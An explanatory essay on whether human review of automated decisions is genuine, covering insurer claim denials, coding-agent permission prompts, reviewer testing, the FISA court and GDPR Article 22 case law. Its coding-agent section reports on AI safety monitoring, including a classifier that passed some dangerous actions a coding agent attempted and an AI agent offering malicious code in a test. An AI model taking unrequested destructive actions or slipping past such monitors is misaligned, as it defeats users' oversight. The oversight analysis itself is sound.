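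The evidence for explaining the AI's reasoning, a popular remedy, is discouraging. In an earlier trial with clinicians, deliberately biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy to 61.7 per cent, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine had found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The EDPS disputes the common assumption that explainable AI improves human oversight.

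### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Automation bias can occur only when the reviewer has evidence to use instead of the machine's answer. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the evidence. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 on a system known inside the company as PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". An algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. If a claim did not match, a company doctor signed the denial in a batch with others.

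According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 5,000 hours at the benefits officer's pace of a minute per file. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of 50 denials took ten seconds.

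Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical judgement. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims that way. He said requiring such a review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

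Muney's account also shows that the cost of scrutiny once worked in patients' favour. A properly reviewed denial could cost the insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims. Once a denial needed only an electronic signature, refusing became cheaper than paying. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Company officials estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test.

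Few patients were likely to expose a mistake. Cigna estimated in one document that only five per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no previous record of the deficiency that the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been justified. The case shows that reading a patient's record could reveal a mistaken denial, but not how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

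Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system did not deny anyone care, since the reviews took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures in the company's spreadsheet counted denials.

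Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. The system gave the doctors nothing to pay attention to, so training them to resist automation bias would have made little difference.

A reviewer may know a case well and still have little freedom to disagree. NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that NaviHealth told its case managers to keep patients' stays within three per cent of the forecast, and later within one per cent, which is less than five hours on a 20-day forecast.

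Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota that month. They allege that it used the forecasts to overrule doctors and disciplined employees who departed from the forecasts. UnitedHealth replied that it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to decide coverage. In 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are, a case manager who saw that a forecast was wrong would still have had good reason to follow it, because departing from it risked discipline.

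### Approving what AI agents do

Software developers now face a similar problem. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs and run commands, some of which could delete files or publish confidential data. Claude Code originally required its user to approve each command and file change. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97 per cent.

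Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. To find out how many dangerous ones got through, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it.

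The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that the volume of requests itself makes reviewers less vigilant, though the testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been those who clicked fastest.

Anthropic then showed the same commands to *auto mode*, a system in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed. If Anthropic had required both the classifier and a human to approve every command, and people had behaved the same way, the catch rate would have been 89.6 per cent, just over half a percentage point higher than with the classifier alone.

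Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and says that removing interruptions makes its customers more productive. The testers were also working on a practice project, where losing a file would not have mattered to them, so they may have checked commands less carefully than developers whose own work was at risk. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is consistent with the test result, but users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded the sessions.

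Many developers had already stopped reviewing commands individually. By June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had pre-approved every command run through a general-purpose tool such as Python. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this amounts to blanket permission. OpenAI found a sizeable minority of its internal users doing the same. It also observed that people approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

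Both companies have responded by asking people less often. Anthropic introduced the classifier as an option in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and in August made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. OpenAI confines Codex to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and lets a second AI agent decide whether to approve requests to act outside it. OpenAI says it wants low-risk everyday actions to be frictionless and higher-risk ones to stop for review.

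Under these arrangements the user mostly monitors the agent and no longer approves each action. Experienced users had been moving in this direction on their own. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent, according to Blockchain News. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they interrupted when something seemed unusual. They may have been watching more closely, but they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks that went wrong more often.

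Replacing the human reviewer also has risks. When Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work, it let 17 per cent through. In these cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some code had not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. A reviewer who read every request carefully would know what she meant, and Anthropic advises against substituting auto mode for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

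### Where human review works

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those plans must be rejected as a matter of taste, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. But a plan describes the proposed work in terms users can compare with what they wanted, and they don't have to read dozens of plans in an afternoon. People who review individual commands poorly may therefore review plans well.

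Reviewers also do better when they know something the system does not. The Parliament Magazine's article cites child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, and notes that millions of people have easily spotted factual errors in answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, the maintainer of an open-source program, who decides which changes go into it, rejected malicious code from an AI agent.

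Medicine also offers some encouraging results. In the 2025 study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those averages held at any error rate, the feedback would improve overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases. Wrong feedback affected students more, lowering their accuracy by 9.6 points.

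These figures support using AI as an adviser, but they are less informative about how well humans catch its mistakes. A hospital's overall accuracy could rise while its staff still accepted many of the AI's errors. A patient with one of the wrongly read X-rays would have been better off if nobody had consulted the AI.

Reviewers who judge independently of the machine can also make mistakes. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that correctly identified every confirmed case of this serious narrowing of a heart valve. Without it, the cardiologists had misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of severe cases. With its help they agreed with each other more and worked faster. But their pattern of reporting remained similar, especially among the most experienced, so they were unlikely to rubber-stamp a wrong answer but also disregarded many correct ones.

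A hospital therefore needs reviewers who can tell when to trust the machine, which usually requires feedback. A doctor who learns a week later which of her overrides were right can adjust. The participants in the heart-sound experiment never had that chance, and neither does a benefits officer who never hears what happened to the claimants.

Even good feedback on single cases will not reveal a problem that shows up only in figures for thousands of claims. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish *real-time* oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from *systemic* oversight, in which someone tracks the system's performance across many cases and can have it redesigned or retrained. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, with tools that track results at scale, may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice that an AI has started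 to fail. In the welfare office, an analyst might find such a problem in an afternoon by comparing this month's refusals with last year's, without reading the files the officer had signed.

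## What a record without refusals shows

A reviewer who approves 1,000 decisions in a row may be missing every error, or the decisions may have been right to begin with. Her colleagues may also have corrected the wrong ones before submitting them, perhaps because she had asked them to.

How surprising her record is depends on the share of decisions that are wrong when they reach her and on her catch rate. If she never refuses a sound decision, the chance that she refuses any particular one is the product of the two. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and she catches 90 per cent of those, that chance is 1.8 per cent. Assuming that errors turn up independently of one another, the chance that she approves 1,000 decisions in a row is 0.982 to the power of 1,000.

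| Wrong decisions reaching the reviewer | Catch rate | Chance of 1,000 approvals and no refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 41% |
| any share | 0% | 100% |

An organisation that admits to an error rate of 2 per cent therefore cannot claim that this reviewer catches most errors. But the record barely distinguishes a careful reviewer who has almost nothing to catch from one who signs without looking. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the reviewer signs without looking at about 71 per cent, which is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

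A longer record helps only if somebody knows the error rate. If 0.1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 95 per cent chance of refusing at least one of the first 3,300 decisions, which the benefits officer gets through in eight days. If the error rate is unknown, one can conclude from 1,000 straight approvals only that, with 95 per cent confidence, the error rate multiplied by the catch rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The record is equally consistent with a reviewer who catches every error when 0.3 per cent of decisions are wrong and one who catches one error in a hundred when 30 per cent are wrong.

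### Planting known errors

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to mix files with known errors in with the real ones. If a manager plants 20 and the reviewer catches none, her catch rate is below about 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a reviewer who caught 14 per cent of errors would miss all 20 only about one time in twenty. Twenty files are enough to expose a rubber stamp but not to prove that a reviewer is excellent, because even if she caught all 20, her true catch rate could be as low as 86 per cent.

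The manager also has to count the error-free files the officer sends back, because an officer who returns files at random will also catch some of the planted errors.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. An office that plants only misspelt names will learn only how well its officer spots misspelt names. If it plants a misread payslip and her screen doesn't show the original, she can't catch the error, but the test is still fair because she would miss a real one for the same reason. The office must also withdraw the planted files after she signs them, before anyone receives a letter.

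Airports do this routinely. Many X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. It typically adds an item to 1 to 4 per cent of bags, records whether the screener reports it, and gives immediate feedback. A screener who inspects 1,000 bags would typically see 10 to 40 planted items, though he may never see a real bomb.

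These tests can show when screeners start to miss things. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, described a study in which checkpoint screeners' detection rate dropped by 2 per cent after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on. The European Union lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, whereas the benefits officer signs for seven hours. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the thesis that reports the European limit, adds that little is known about how performance changes over time.

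Measuring one screener is harder than measuring a whole checkpoint. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling a screener's results until the sample is large and using a big library of items that represents what screeners need to find. A screener who spots 16 of 20 planted items could have a true detection rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent. For one who spots 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent. Difficulty also matters, because a knife seen edge-on in a crowded suitcase is much harder to find than one lying flat in an empty bag.

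### Time, changes, withdrawals and appeals

Where nobody adds deliberate errors to test reviewers, other records can help. A very short time per case can rule out scrutiny, as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim does. A longer time cannot prove that scrutiny took place, because a file may stay open while the reviewer is away.

A reviewer who sends drafts back for correction may never need to refuse a final version. Counting the changes she requests, other than spelling corrections, is therefore better than counting refusals. A withdrawal is also effectively a refusal if the applicant gives up after learning that the reviewer will say no. But applicants withdraw for other reasons too, so someone has to record why.

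Appeals give a second opinion only on cases that people contest, and Cigna expected just 5 per cent of patients to appeal. An independent examiner can avoid this problem by picking approved cases at random and deciding them again from the original evidence. If the examiner checks 300 and finds none wrong, the error rate among approved cases is probably below 1 per cent.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

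The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a hard case because it almost never refuses final applications, yet there is good evidence that it reads them. This American court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of acting for foreign powers, including spies and terrorists, and its judges normally hear only from the government. In 2013 press reports often said that the court approved more than 99 per cent of applications, and many people took this as proof that it was a rubber stamp.

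The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), replied in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this figure covered only final applications. The government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. One of the court's lawyers checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses for the judge. The judge then indicates whether he or she is inclined to approve the application, wants more information or would impose conditions, so the government usually knows the answer before it files a final version. In response, the government can amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it.

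Walton reported that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 had undergone substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. He acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgement call. He also pointed out that judges refused five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, an even higher approval rate than the surveillance court's. The surveillance court is therefore not unusual in rarely refusing applications, but the approval rates don't show that either system catches errors.

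The law professor Stephen Vladeck called the data "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was objecting to, CIO reported. A judge who shortens a wiretap from 90 days to 60 adds one to the count, as does a judge who discovers that the target is the wrong man. The American public radio station KBIA (2013) raised the concern that the court might be working too closely with the government's lawyers, since its staff sometimes met them two or three times a week. The staff could equally be using those meetings to question the lawyers.

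Since 2015 the law has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish how many applications the surveillance court receives, grants, modifies and denies, according to the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) put this count beside its own for 2025, and the two give very different impressions of the court. By the department's count, the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and modified eight.

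The courts' administrative office counted 257 *proposed* applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. These figures include requests that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them. The court modified or denied 39 per cent of the proposed applications, including partial denials, but denied only about 1 per cent in full.

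Judges and staff who signed without reading probably could not have produced such figures. But a catch rate also depends on the errors the court missed, which a count of changes does not include.

*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (Horowitz, 2019), the Justice Department Inspector General's testimony to a Senate committee, describes errors in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and the total had reached 17 by the last. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The three renewal applications also did not mention that an interview in January 2017 had cast serious doubt on a key source.

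A judge could have read every page closely without noticing these problems, because the missing facts were in the government's files. In an ordinary trial, the other side's lawyer might have raised those facts. Targets of ordinary wiretaps can sometimes challenge the wiretaps later in court, but Horowitz noted that these surveillance orders had not faced such challenges. Appeals therefore provide almost no evidence about how many of the court's approvals were wrong.

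Horowitz then examined whether the Page case was exceptional. His office selected 29 approved applications from eight FBI field offices. For each one, the FBI was supposed to keep a "Woods file" with a document supporting every factual statement, and the agent and a supervisor both had to sign a form confirming that the file was complete. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reports that the FBI could not find four of the files and that the other 25 all had problems, about 20 per application on average.

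The government later told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). It considered four of them material, meaning relevant to whether there were sufficient grounds for surveillance. One of the four was in an application that said the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that he did so to provoke law enforcement officers. The auditors also found that the files generally did not show how thoroughly supervisors had reviewed them. The court was therefore relying on an earlier sign-off that may itself have involved little scrutiny.

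The government argues that none of the 209 errors undermined the grounds for surveillance. If so, the court may have made no wrong decisions in those cases. But the Justice Department was judging its own applications, and the Inspector General did not assess how serious the errors were. His auditors also started from the statements in each application, so they were not looking for facts the FBI had left out, which were a large part of the problem in the Page case. The sample of 29 applications was small and was not chosen at random. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no wrong approvals would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent.

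On this evidence, the court probably scrutinises the applications but has little ability to check the facts behind them. It can notice when a request is too broad or the stated facts are too weak. It might catch a large share of these errors, although nobody has measured this. It probably catches almost none of the facts that the FBI gets wrong or leaves out, unless the application contradicts itself. Spending more time on each application would do little to change this.

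### What an organisation would need to publish

An organisation that says its sign-off is scrutiny should publish enough for outsiders to check the claim:

- How many cases people first submitted, and how many of those the reviewer approved unchanged, changed in substance or refused. Cases withdrawn after an objection from the reviewer need their own line.
- How many errors the organisation planted, how many the reviewer caught, and how often she refused sound cases. It should give separate results for each kind of error, because a high catch rate for wrong dates could hide a low one for missing medical evidence.
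- How long reviewers spent on each case, including the share they approved in a few seconds, since an average can hide batches that nobody opened.
- How many errors independent examiners found when they compared a random sample of approved cases with the original evidence.
- How many approvals people challenged and how many were reversed, alongside the number of people who had the right to challenge one and knew about it.

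The examiners should not announce which cases they will check. The FBI and the Justice Department already ran accuracy reviews of surveillance applications, but Horowitz found that they told field offices in advance which ones they would examine, giving agents time to gather missing documents. Even so, the reviews found about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications covered.

In the welfare office, the officer would spend 20 minutes a month reviewing 20 planted files at her present pace. An examiner would need 100 hours, or about 14 working days, to decide 300 of her signed refusals again at 20 minutes each. An agency that signs 420 refusals a day could spare an examiner for that long once a year.

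## GDPR Article 22 and the test of meaningful human involvement

The benefits officer's one-minute reviews could also change her agency's legal duties to claimants. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts significant decisions that software makes without a human. The restriction does not apply if a person plays a real part in the decision, which lawyers call *meaningful human involvement*. If the person signs only as a formality, the decision still counts as *solely automated* and the restriction applies.

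Limits on solely automated decisions are older than the GDPR. A French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and companies could use such profiles, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted the same criterion. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the GDPR kept this right and added an explicit right to have a human intervene.

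### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards makes no decision of its own, because a human chose beforehand which cards to accept. A lettings platform does make a decision if it weighs someone's letting history, payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords, and then blocks the lease.

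Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, because it determines what the claimant is entitled to. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and fully automated recruitment as examples of similarly significant effects. Recommending films would not normally have such an effect. The ICO says the same type of decision may affect some people greatly and others hardly at all. If an organisation cannot reliably tell the two groups apart, the ICO advises it to protect everyone.

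An organisation may automate a significant decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

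The welfare office has no contract with its claimants, and someone who needs money for food can hardly give free consent. So if the officer's part in the refusals is a formality, her agency needs a law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants. It probably needs one for its approvals too, because no human is involved in them and a claimant who gets too little has also received a decision with legal effects.

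### What counts as token involvement

Europe's national data protection regulators warned in their WP251 guidelines, revised in February 2018, that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The regulators wrote that for oversight to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. They also told organisations to record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

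The benefits officer has the authority and may well have the competence. But in one minute she cannot consider all the relevant data for a claim that depends on a medical report, so her refusal of such a claim is solely automated. The clerk at the motor vehicle office would fail the test because he lacks authority, however much he knew about the driver's insurance.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a similar claim about human review. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which its software had flagged. Uber said the decisions were not solely automated because employees on a specialist risk team had made them. A district court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than a symbolic act. The drivers had also had no chance to put their side to those employees. The court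 held that Article 22 applied, so Uber had to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions.

The ruling matters partly because Uber had to prove that a human was involved. A dismissed driver cannot know how long an employee in another country looked at his file, or what was on the screen. Uber could have produced that evidence, and it lost because it did not. If other courts take the same approach, a signature alone will not prove human involvement.

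A reviewer could pass the test in WP251 while stopping few errors, because the test concerns how she works. The participants in the heart-sound experiment missed many of the AI's errors but would probably have passed, as would the recruiters and bankers who often overrode a discriminatory AI without correcting its bias. Human involvement can therefore remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 without making it more accurate or fairer.

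A catch rate would be hard to use as the legal test instead, because measuring one takes time and a claimant needs to know on the day of the refusal what rights she has. But a regulator could treat a very low catch rate as evidence that a reviewer is not really considering the data.

### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to involve people in decisions, but it also gives them a reason to pretend.

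Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and uses software to score them. Reading each application for ten minutes would take about 167 hours. The employer could instead admit that the software makes the rejections. It would then need one of the three exceptions, and would have to tell applicants about the automation, explain its logic and review the cases of those who asked. If 50 applicants asked and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 17 hours. A manager who clicked "reject" every three seconds would finish all 1,000 applications in 50 minutes. If nobody questioned this arrangement, the employer would avoid all of these requirements.

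The applicants would be worse off than if the employer had openly automated the decisions. Nobody would have read their applications, and the employer would now deny them the right to have somebody do so. They would keep their other rights under the GDPR, such as the right to see their personal data, but those do not oblige the employer to reconsider its decisions.

An applicant who suspects that the human review was a formality can challenge the decision under Article 22 only if it was solely automated, but the evidence for that is in the employer's files. The Amsterdam ruling helps her only once she is in court. An organisation that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but this will deter it only if it expects to be investigated.

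A stricter legal test for human review works only if regulators inspect what reviewers actually do. Under a stricter test, genuine review takes more effort, while clicking to approve without review is just as easy as before.

### How far SCHUFA closes that route

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a version of this problem in which the software and the human belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay and sends the score to banks and other businesses. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA for information about her data and score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

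If that were right, OQ would have had nobody to ask about how the score was calculated. SCHUFA knew but said it had decided nothing, while the bank that made the decision might not know how the score worked. The court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 this way. It held, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the German judges' finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which binds an organisation even if the person affected never invokes it.

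Under the ruling, a credit agency can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the sign-off to another organisation's employee. The agency now needs one of the article's three exceptions for its own scoring, and must explain that scoring to the people concerned. But its legal position depends on how its customers use the scores, which it may not be able to observe.

The ruling's effect is less clear for an organisation that both runs the software and employs the reviewer. On a narrow reading, SCHUFA remedies the gap between two companies. A welfare office has no such gap, since it holds the file, the software's output and the officer's signature, and WP251 already requires it to show that her review is real. On a broad reading, any automated score counts as the decision if a human draws strongly on it, whoever employs that person.

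Austria's Supreme Administrative Court leaned towards the broad reading two weeks later. The country's public employment service had planned to use an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which would affect the help they received. Advisers were to have the final say, and a lower court had accepted this as enough to avoid Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back to the lower court to establish how far the score would determine what the advisers did. Instructions telling the advisers to use their own judgement were not enough to answer that question.

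The SCHUFA and WP251 tests can lead to different results. A bank clerk might spend half an hour on every application, read all the evidence and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because low scores predict default well. Under WP251 the clerk's involvement is meaningful, so the bank's decision falls outside Article 22. Under SCHUFA the score may still be an automated decision by the agency, because the bank draws strongly on it. These results are consistent because the agency and the bank are responsible for different steps. But if a court applied the broad reading inside a single organisation, a decision might still fall under Article 22 despite careful human review, if the reviewer usually agreed with the software.

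The judges in SCHUFA did not define "draws strongly". A refusal rate close to 100 per cent for low scores was enough in that case, but they gave no guidance on a rate of 70 per cent, or on a lender that adds a second factor and gives it little weight. A lender might respond by making its staff look at payslips and bank statements, or by adding a box to the form that says they did. The ruling gives people a better argument against nominal review, but they still need evidence of how the reviewer worked.

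In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what explanation people can demand for automated decisions in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data, such as a higher recorded income, would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

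The court tied this right to the person's ability to contest the decision. An organisation that can explain a refusal in this way has much of what it needs to account for it. But the ruling also gives organisations more reason to use nominal review and claim that a human decided, because a decision that falls outside Article 22 may also fall outside this duty to explain.

### The UK's new Articles 22A to 22D

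The UK has reduced that temptation by making it easier for organisations to admit that a decision is automated. On 5 February 2026, four new articles replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR. Article 22A puts the regulators' test into the statute by defining a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

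An organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or consent for every significant automated decision. Article 22B keeps conditions of that kind only for decisions that use sensitive data. It also bars automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. For all other decisions, an organisation needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data and the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A benefits office that relies on medical reports would still face the stricter conditions, because health data are sensitive.

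The new articles do not define meaningful involvement, but Article 22D allows a minister to declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not include it. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. A government could use this power to declare that one-click approvals do not count as meaningful involvement, or that a weak form of review is good enough.

For now, the most detailed account is the ICO's guidance, which it published as a draft on 31 March 2026 and still labelled a draft in June. It expects the reviewer to:

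- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

None of these mentions a minimum time, although a reviewer with 60 seconds will struggle with the last one.

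The reviewer has to do this for every person. The ICO rejects spot checks because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If the benefits officer opened seven random files a day for 20 minutes each and signed the other 413 unread, those 413 refusals would still be solely automated. The spot checks might make her colleagues more careful and prevent more errors than 420 hurried glances, but they would not change the legal status of the unread files. Running the checks and also complying with Article 22C may well protect claimants better than asking her to glance at every file, and the agency could do both.

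An organisation also cannot count the people who designed the software or entered the data as meaningful human involvement. Designers finish their work before the software assesses a particular person, so they cannot change that person's outcome. A review after the decision has taken effect is too late to count under Article 22A, although it may satisfy the duty to provide human intervention on request.

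### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

The ICO also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, which typically score each candidate for "fit". Most of the employers believed the tools only supported human decisions, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that the employers were using them to make solely automated decisions.

The employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who advanced. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate and can open all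 their answers. She reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

One recruitment round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. The manager carefully assesses the successful candidate but not the rejected candidates, who most need protection from a faulty score. An employer that samples her work would need to ask her about the rejections, because asking her to justify her hires would reveal only the careful assessments.

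These findings suggest that the incentive to pretend is only part of the problem. Many employers seem to have sincerely believed that their managers were deciding, perhaps because they looked at the instructions rather than at what the managers did with 500 applications. The findings do not show how many candidates were wrongly rejected. The scores might have sorted them well, in which case careful reading would have changed little. But the candidates were entitled to safeguards either way, and an employer that believes a human decided has no reason to offer them.

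The ICO gives employers a choice between ensuring meaningful human involvement for every candidate and accepting that the decisions are automated and applying the safeguards. It acknowledges that employers buy these tools to save labour, which makes the second option more realistic for large recruitment rounds. Some employers already automate openly. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

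California sets a test close to the one in WP251, but in regulations rather than guidance. The state's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. They apply when a business uses a technology's output, without human involvement, to make a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, a standard similar to "drawing strongly" in SCHUFA, but the agency removed that part. A California lender whose staff review each application in this way, but nearly always follow the score, is therefore likely to fall outside the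 rules.

### The Digital Omnibus

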